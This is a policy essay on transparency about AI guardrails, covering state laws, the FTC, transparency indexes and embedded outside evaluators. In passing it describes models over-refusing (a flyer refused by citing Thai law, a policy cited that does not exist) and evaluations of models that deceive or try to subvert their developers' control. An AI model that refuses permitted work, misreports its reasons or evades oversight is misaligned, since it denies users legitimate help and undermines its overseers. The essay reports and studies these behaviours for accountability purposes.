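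California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

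Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but California's public records law does not cover those summaries.

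The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this text but requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, so New York officials could see whether a cloud company holds a large stake in a developer that rents its chips. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the duties may grow.

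Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

The fines in California and New York are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the earlier version of New York's law had allowed $10 million and $30 million. At its May rate, Anthropic earned $1 million about every 11 minutes. Bad publicity or the loss of a customer would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

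### Whether the state laws reach everyday behaviour

California and New York both set two conditions for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

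The flyer refusal meets neither condition. A political slant across a billion answers would not meet either one, because those answers are not a single incident and the slant is not on the list of three. The framework, the risk summaries and the incident reports can therefore omit such a slant.

Of the remaining provisions, the requirement to publish "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" is the most likely to make developers disclose guardrails, but the most natural way to comply is to publish a usage policy. A court might read the phrase more broadly, to include a rule that the model must not criticise monarchs, though even then it would not cover a tendency the model acquired in training. The ban on false statements covers only what developers say about catastrophic risk and their frameworks, so a false claim of political neutrality would be a matter for ordinary consumer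 law.

California's legislators intended SB 53 to be narrow. An analysis for the State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. A separate California law does cover ordinary models. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, it requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data. That documentation could show that a model was trained on Thai state media, for example, but not what the developer taught it afterwards.

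### How thresholds decide who is covered

Whether these laws cover a developer depends mainly on how much compute it uses to train a model. The table gives the cost of a run at each threshold, using the chip speed assumed for the illustrative training run and October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour.

| Operations used in training | Approximate cost of the run | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $190,000 | The EU generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose |
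| 10²⁵ | $19 million | The EU presumes systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | $190 million | California and New York treat a model above this as a frontier model |

A common estimate of the compute behind a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3. V3.2 was one of the models the Oversight Board tested, and it refused frequently. But it is not a frontier model under California or New York law unless later training multiplied the total about thirtyfold.

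The state laws count later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for post-training, only the total crosses the threshold. The definition does not mention compute that another company used to train a teacher model, so a distilled model may stay below the threshold even if it has picked up its teacher's refusals.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. MiniMax and Z.ai earned far less than that in 2025, so they would have had to publish only the short report, even after a very large training run. Because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

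Operators are mostly exempt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on somebody else's model are not frontier developers in New York. The state law does not cover a travel company's system prompt that forbids political flyers, for example, but a federal agency buying the same product could ask for that prompt.

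Compute is a reasonable proxy for dangerous abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much a model influences what people read. A modest model inside a popular search engine may answer far more political questions than a huge model that only engineers use, so the number of users would be a better test for rules about bias. The EU has some room to use such a test, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk partly because of its reach. California's technology department must start recommending updates to the state's definitions by January 2027, but those updates are meant to keep the definitions focused on the technical frontier.

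### The FTC's theory of hidden steering

The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a different approach, based on the existing ban on deceiving consumers in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed policy statement, which it released on 1 July. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the argument:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, which implies that the systems aim for the best answer they can give.
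2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without making this clear, is probably deceiving them.
4. The company's motive does not matter, even if it is trying to comply with a state law.

The FTC's proposed policy statement would cover any company that markets an AI system, with no compute threshold. A company could avoid liability by telling consumers clearly what its system prioritizes over accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), ordinary mistakes, blocks on illegal content and measures against cyberattacks raise no problem under the FTC's theory.

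This theory is a poor fit for an open refusal to write a flyer, because the user can see the refusal and it distorts no facts. The theory would better fit a developer secretly training its model to give a flattering history of the Thai monarchy. A model that cites a nonexistent company policy misleads the user, but usually by accident, and the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no later step. Even a final statement would create no new legal duty. The FTC would have to sue a company and persuade a court that it had broken Section 5. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

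The FTC's evidence about what consumers expect is weak. The statement claims that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without further checking. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a news article about an Anthropic report, which found that users checked important facts in 8.7% of conversations. People who don't check an answer may be busy or uninterested, so the FTC would need to ask them whether they expect neutrality.

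### Proposals that would cover ordinary refusals

Disclosure rules could require developers to publish their model specifications and every change to them. SB 53 already has a 30-day rule for safety frameworks, which could be extended to specifications. System prompts would need a much shorter deadline. The code that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was active for only 16 hours, so with a month's delay, users would not have known about it while it was active. Publishing system prompts automatically, as Willison recommended, would avoid the delay.

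The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. Meta has done something similar since 2024, telling users when it deletes a post because of a government request.

Such notices are harder to produce for a chatbot. A safety filter can record which rule blocked an answer, and an operator knows what it wrote in a system prompt. But a refusal that comes from training leaves no such record, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. If the law demanded a specific reason every time, companies would have to invent some of them. To give an honest notice, a company must sometimes tell the user that the cause is unknown.

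The Board also recommends that companies disclose government requests that affect a model's output, at any stage from training to everyday use, and explain how they responded. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about requests to remove content. Those requests identify specific content, but an official may ask an AI company only to make its model "more responsible" about an election. A reporting rule would therefore need to include informal requests. It would also need to cover both the company's home government and foreign ones. Secrecy laws would still prevent companies from disclosing some requests, and officials could avoid leaving a record by hinting at what they want.

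### Objections and replies

Companies have a good security reason to keep some guardrails secret. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon, and the company closes an account after five attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting through. If publishing the filter's details raised the miss rate to 10%, that chance would rise to 41%. With a hundred attempts, the attacker would have a 63% chance even against the secret filter, so secrecy helps most when the company also limits attempts.

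This is a reason to withhold a weapon filter's exact wording, but a poor reason to hide that a model refuses to criticise monarchs, since a user who gets around that rule gets a flyer that is legal in most countries. Regulators can ask what subject a filter covers without asking for its technical details, as OMB does by asking only which types of output filters restrict.

Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty, because detailed instructions for raters can be expensive to develop and a competitor could copy them. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding secrets such as a model's parameters. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. The developer initially decides what counts as a secret, so it could easily use this protection as an excuse to withhold other information.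 OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both have published long specifications, which suggests that the rules are not their most valuable secret.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court protects a speaker's choices about what to say and what to leave out, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it said the government may not "un-bias" private expression. In comments to the FTC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model. Requiring a company to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would compel it to profess a belief, which courts rarely allow.

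The three groups nevertheless support some disclosure rules. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The groups think model cards and existing system prompts might qualify, because a company would only be releasing facts or text it already has. They also cite a 2026 study by Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. They are more doubtful about mandatory test scores, since researchers have found persistent flaws in the tests.

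By the same reasoning, a law requiring companies to publish their existing model specifications would be safer than one requiring them to write new ones. But a company could avoid the duty by never writing its rules down. A purchasing contract avoids much of this problem, since a vendor that objects can decline to sell.

Szóka and colleagues, of the think tank TechFreedom, go further and argue that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without judging accuracy itself. In 2004, the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have required evaluating the news. They consider promises such as xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" too vague to prove false. They also think consumers don't need the FTC's help, since anyone can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers.

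Their comparison with Fox News is persuasive where a company makes only a vague promise, but their faith in comparison shopping is less so. A user can easily notice when one chatbot refuses to write a flyer and another writes it, but someone who compared only a few answers would miss a slant that appears only across thousands, like the favouritism Finke and Casper measured.

Disclosure can also help officials punish views they dislike. The FTC's proposed statement gives "equity" and correcting "historical injustices" as examples of goals that might distort a model. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects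 that the FTC treats removing bias as deception. A lender that corrected a discriminatory model might then worry that the correction was illegal.

Asking every company for the same facts, without asking it to judge its own politics, would reduce this danger but not remove it, because officials could still use published rules to decide whom to target. Anthropic stated its two limits on military use openly, and the department punished it for insisting on them. A disclosure law could forbid agencies to penalise a company only for what it disclosed. That protection would be hard to apply to purchasing, where the government may legitimately choose one model over another because of its rules.

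### A model clause and the Thai flyer

A buyer could put the following clause in a contract, and a legislature could adapt it:

> 1. For each model version, the developer shall publish its written rules on contested subjects and on whose instructions the model follows, with the date each rule took effect.
> 2. The developer, and any company that hosts or resells the model, shall publish its system prompts and the subjects its filters block. It may withhold details that would help someone cause physical harm or break into a computer, if it names the subject and gives the reason.
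> 3. When a law, a rule or a filter causes a refusal, the product shall show the user which one. If the company cannot identify the cause, the product shall show a notice of that.
> 4. Every six months, the developer shall publish every government request to change the model's output, including requests from its own government, and its response to each, unless a law forbids this.
> 5. After a written complaint about a refusal, the developer shall send the model the refused request and a matched request 20 times each, and give the complainant both sets of results.

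Suppose a user in Australia had complained under this clause when Gemini 3 Pro refused the flyer about the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté laws. If Gemini refused 14 of 20 flyers about the Thai king in the repeated requests and none of 20 about King Charles III, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The published rules would show whether Google had told Gemini to apply Thai law to a user in Australia. The list of government requests would show whether Thai officials had asked for this. A complainant using the Gemini app would also learn whether a filter had affected the response.

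If Google disclosed no such rule or request, the complainant could compare Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote every critical flyer and poem the Board asked for. If Google had published the same rules for both models, those rules alone could not explain why only one refused. Either Gemini 3 Pro's refusals came from training and not from a written rule, in which case Google should correct the model, or the disclosure was incomplete, which only an audit could establish.

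## How to judge whether disclosures are complete and true

A disclosure is complete if it contains what a reader needs to judge a claim, and true if it matches what the company and its model do. If Google published no rule about the Thai king, for example, a reader could not tell whether Google had no such rule or had kept it private. A company can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a developer runs ten unrelated tests for political slant, and its model has a 30% chance of passing each one. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the developer publishes only a test that the model passed, every figure in its report may be correct, but the report will still mislead people.

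### How the Transparency Index awards points

The main attempt to measure completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers has published since 2023. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the flagship models of 13 companies. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and compute. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use, including the developer's rules. Each adequate disclosure earns one point, and the scoring has four steps:

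1. The team asks the company for a report that addresses all 100 indicators. If the company declines, the team searches its public documents instead.
2. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025, they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.
3. The company sees its provisional scores and can object, explain or publish more. In 2025, this step raised the average score by almost 10 points.
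4. The team publishes the final scores and the reports behind them.

The standard for a point has risen. In the first two editions, a company could earn one for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training. But a company can still earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. For instance, a developer that rents chips may not know how much energy its training run used. Giving it the point is fair, but it means a company can score on energy use without readers learning the figure.

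A missing point doesn't prove that a company kept something secret. For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for disclosures. On average, for each company, the agent found useful information on 13 indicators that the human searchers had missed, and missed information they had found on 8. The team combined the two searches before scoring, but both may have missed some public documents.

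### Why the average fell

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 companies on the same indicators used to assess 10 companies in October 2023. The average score rose from 37 to 58, partly because the researchers began asking companies for reports, which the companies used to publish new information on about 17 indicators each.

The 2025 average was 40.69, which the researchers give as both 40 and 41. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier 58 because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 are missing from the 2025 edition, and the four newcomers scored low: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the apparent fall.

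Companies' willingness to take part is better evidence of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The list of companies had changed here too, but all nine that appear in both editions wrote their own reports in 2024, and all except Anthropic and Mistral did so again in 2025. One company that refused said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

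Changes at individual companies are also more informative than the average. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points. All five were scored on the new indicators, so tougher questions alone are unlikely to explain the large drops at Meta and Mistral. (Wan and colleagues also give Meta 28 and Anthropic 43 in one passage, but only 31 and 46 fit their average.) The clearest decline in disclosure was at AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

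IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition. It even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM has shown that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but this is weaker evidence about frontier developers. The $10 million is less than a hundredth of the cost of the illustrative frontier run, and IBM probably has fewer secrets that a leading competitor would want.

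The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website. It covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. It therefore predates California's frontier law, OpenAI's current Model Spec and DeepSeek's risk policy, so officials should not quote its scores to describe these companies today.

### Scores on guardrails and compute

Three groups of indicators deal most directly with guardrails. Behaviour policy covers what the model may and may not do, how it should respond, its default system prompt, and whether users can see its intermediate reasoning. Usage policy covers who may use the model and for what, how the company enforces its terms, and whether its rules differ by region. The safeguards group covers what protections the developer added in post-training, which risks they address, how well they work, and how the developer prevents theft of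 the model.

| Developer | Behaviour policy (of 4) | Usage policy (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Training compute (of 9) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| xAI | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

Frontier developers disclosed most of what the index covers about their models' intended behaviour but very little about compute. Only IBM and Writer published how much compute their final training runs used. The models that outsiders believe used the most compute came from some of the most secretive developers. The public therefore has to trust the developer or an outside estimate to tell whether a model crosses a legal threshold such as 10²⁶ operations.

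A company can score highly on guardrails with limited disclosure. It can earn the system prompt point by publishing the default prompt for a single product. In July 2025, xAI was publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, but Willison could not find among them the instruction that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. Meta earned three of the four points for behaviour policy while its 200-page internal chatbot rules were still private.

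The index also has gaps that matter for political questions. None of its 100 indicators covers whether a company lists government requests to change its model's answers. The indicator most relevant to the flyer about the Thai king is the one on regional differences in policy. Anthropic earned that point, but the indicator covers only written policies.

### Documents and understanding

Critics can fairly object that companies earn points on the index for publishing documents, whether or not those documents help readers understand the model. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts others would need to repeat those tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell a capable model from one that was trained on the answers. Only three published evidence of how well their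 safeguards work.

Every indicator also counts equally, so the point all 13 companies earned for publishing their terms of use is worth as much as one for disclosing a system prompt. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores partly reflect effort. Companies gained almost 10 points on average by corresponding with the researchers, so the five-point gap between Anthropic and Google may mean little.

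A good defence of the index is that outsiders can check a company's claims only after it has made them. Willison found the gap in xAI's account because he had a published record to search. The researchers publish the evidence behind each score, so a buyer can ignore the total and read the few answers that matter. The index is more useful as a list of questions to ask a company than as a ranking. The researchers also disclose their own ties. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the EU's code of practice.

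### METR's staff inside Anthropic

To check whether a disclosure is true, somebody has to compare it with the company's training records, internal tests and the prompts it actually uses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some serious failures happen during training or internal use. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the reasoning holds for guardrails too, because tests on a finished model seldom show why it refuses.

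In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require redactions. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators cannot own its shares or depend on it financially.

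The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a redaction right can matter. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

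Readers of that report at least know the conclusion and that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which had more than one plausible interpretation. Redactions can be lighter, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Almost nothing those companies withheld was important to its conclusions. A study of political refusals would probably contain fewer commercial secrets than a study of how a company speeds up its research.

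Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges writes that METR has too few staff for the job and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties. An accountant with such ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR's lack of lasting authority is the more serious problem. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors, and METR could only tell the public about it.

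### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms fall short.

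Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of those terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI supplies the compute, equipment and workspace.

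OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public if it discovered that those models follow a different, unpublished specification. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions.

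Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model's refusal began with a phone call from an official, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation to report this. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

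METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

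None of these published plans covers political slant or refusals on contested subjects, so they add no check by insiders on OpenAI's statement that its models are balanced by default.

### Checks with the law behind them

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Developers cannot call them off, which is a clear advantage over the arrangements with METR and Transluce. Like the other state rules, the audits will probably cover catastrophic risks but not ordinary answers about politics. How much they reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the public sees the report, what the developer can redact, and what happens after a bad result. Companies pay for their own financial audits, and American lawmakers responded to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s by creating a separate board to inspect the auditors.

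Governments also test models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could examine DeepSeek's open-weight models without DeepSeek's help. For closed models, government testers usually rely on agreements with the developers, and they have no power to fine a company. They may also share their government's interests. An American agency is well placed to expose Chinese propaganda in a model, but its findings will be less credible on whether an American model favours the White House.

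The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The public sees little of the information the office obtains, because officials must protect trade secrets.

| Checker | Access | Who pays | Limits on publication | If the company refuses |
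|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six staff | Anthropic's criteria rule out financial dependence | Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto | METR can disclose the redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records for six weeks | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI provides compute and equipment | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Transluce can report the refusal and appeal to a board committee |
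| EU AI Office | Documents and model access, by legal demand | Taxpayers | Officials must protect trade secrets | The Commission can fine the company |

### The White House accord and the comparison with brokers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The accord is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports.

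Having an outside auditor report to a board committee is sensible, and large companies already handle their accounts this way. But the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe send the report to the company's own directors, and outsiders may never see it. The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote him as saying the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

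Three of the companies had begun planning a body for that purpose before the accord. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks started before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they then went ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

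Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA can demand members' records, publish its disciplinary decisions, and fine or expel members. A firm it expels usually has to stop trading with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

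The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such agency above it. No law would make developers join either, so a company that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. The founders would also fund the authority, so a harsh finding against one of them would upset a funder. Unless a government steps in, the founders will also decide what records the authority can see, what it can publish and what a member can redact. Its planned work is about safety, so it may never examine a claim about political neutrality.

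### Would a standards body inform the public or shut out rivals?

One argument for the authority is that it could make developers' claims easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic define political bias so differently that readers cannot compare their scores, and most safety claims have the same problem. If every developer ran the same tests and published the results in the same form, buyers could choose between them more easily. Competitors also have the skill and the commercial incentive to spot each other's misleading claims, and they could revise detailed standards faster than a legislature.

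Scott objects that the companies would be writing their own restraints. The costs would also fall unevenly. If certifying a model cost $10 million, that would be about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, but about 5% of what MiniMax was spending at an annual rate. Some standards could exclude a rival whatever its budget. For example, a developer whose users download the model could not meet a requirement to monitor users and close suspicious accounts, which a company that runs its own service could meet easily.

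Such rules would matter most if organisations outside the authority, such as cloud companies or government buyers, accepted only certified models. The voluntary standard would then work like a licence, with terms written by the largest developers. Google helped found the authority, owns a large cloud business and competes with the developers that would apply for certification.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that large developers support to advance AI safety, offers a little evidence. Wan and colleagues scored five of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) between 31 and 46, in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. They found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. Membership has not made these companies unusually open, but there is no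 sign that it has made them more secretive either. Because the forum does not certify anyone, we can't tell from its record whether certification would shut out rivals.

The authority could both inform the public and protect its founders, and its conduct will show which matters more to it. If informing the public matters more, it would publish the founders' failures as well as their passes. It would also let any developer apply, charge small developers less, and write separate tests for open-weight models where the ordinary tests make no sense. It would help if a public agency could reject its rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject FINRA's. If the first standards resemble what the three founders already do, and their first practical effect is to keep competitors out of government contracts, Scott's objection will look right.

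### How much checking a claim needs

Some claims are hard to verify even with full access, such as OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of n answers and finds no bias. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a rate of 0.01% or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs:

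n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 answers

The sample has to come from real conversations, which only the company and people it gives access can see. Reading 30,000 answers by hand would take months, so the auditor would probably use a model to grade them. If 0.01% of the answers were biased, the sample would contain about three biased answers, but a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of fair answers would produce about 900 false alarms. The result would mostly reflect the grader's errors unless people checked the flagged answers and some of the rest.

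An auditor could learn more from a smaller sample by testing only political questions. If 5% of political answers were biased, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one biased answer. A claim about political answers is therefore more useful to a buyer and easier to check than a claim about all answers.

### A checklist for "our model is politically neutral"

A journalist or buyer who comes across this claim could work through these questions in order. The company's public documents are enough to answer the early ones, but most of the later ones require its cooperation.

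1. What does the company mean by neutral? A claim without a definition cannot be false, so it isn't worth much.
2. Which countries, languages and subjects did the company test? A good result on American politics may not carry over to foreign governments, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
3. Which model version, product and settings did it test, and when?
4. What is the percentage a percentage of? Ask for the rate among political answers.
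5. Has the company published the questions, the grading instructions and every test it ran, including those with poor results? If not, a single good score may be the best of many.
6. Who graded the answers? If a model did, look for a check by people who disagree with one another about politics.
7. Do the published rules cover each layer of guardrail, including operators' system prompts and cloud companies' filters? Compare dated versions of the rules with dated changes in the model's answers.
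8. Has the company disclosed government requests about the model's answers, including informal ones? If it reports none, ask whether it means that it received none or that it doesn't count them.
9. Has anyone outside the company repeated the test or seen the internal records? Find out who chose and paid them, what they asked for and did not get, and what the company removed from their report.
10. What happens if the claim is false? A buyer can write the definition, the test and a right to cancel into the contract. If the company will advertise neutrality but won't accept such a clause, the buyer should treat the claim as marketing.

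## Ways to reduce dependence on a few developers

Users can change the guardrails of a model that anyone can download. Public compute and competition law reduce dependence less directly, by helping new developers train models and helping customers change suppliers, but whoever trains a model still sets its guardrails. Spreading AI more widely also makes oversight harder, because governments can watch a few companies more easily than thousands of users.

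### Changing a downloaded model

An open-weight model is released as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People who run the model on their own computers write their own system prompt, choose their own filters and need no account with the developer. A licence may restrict what they do, but the developer usually cannot see whether they follow it.

A model's downloaded weights retain behavior from the original training, but further training can change it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity chose the subjects and the answers, so its policy on bias replaced DeepSeek's.

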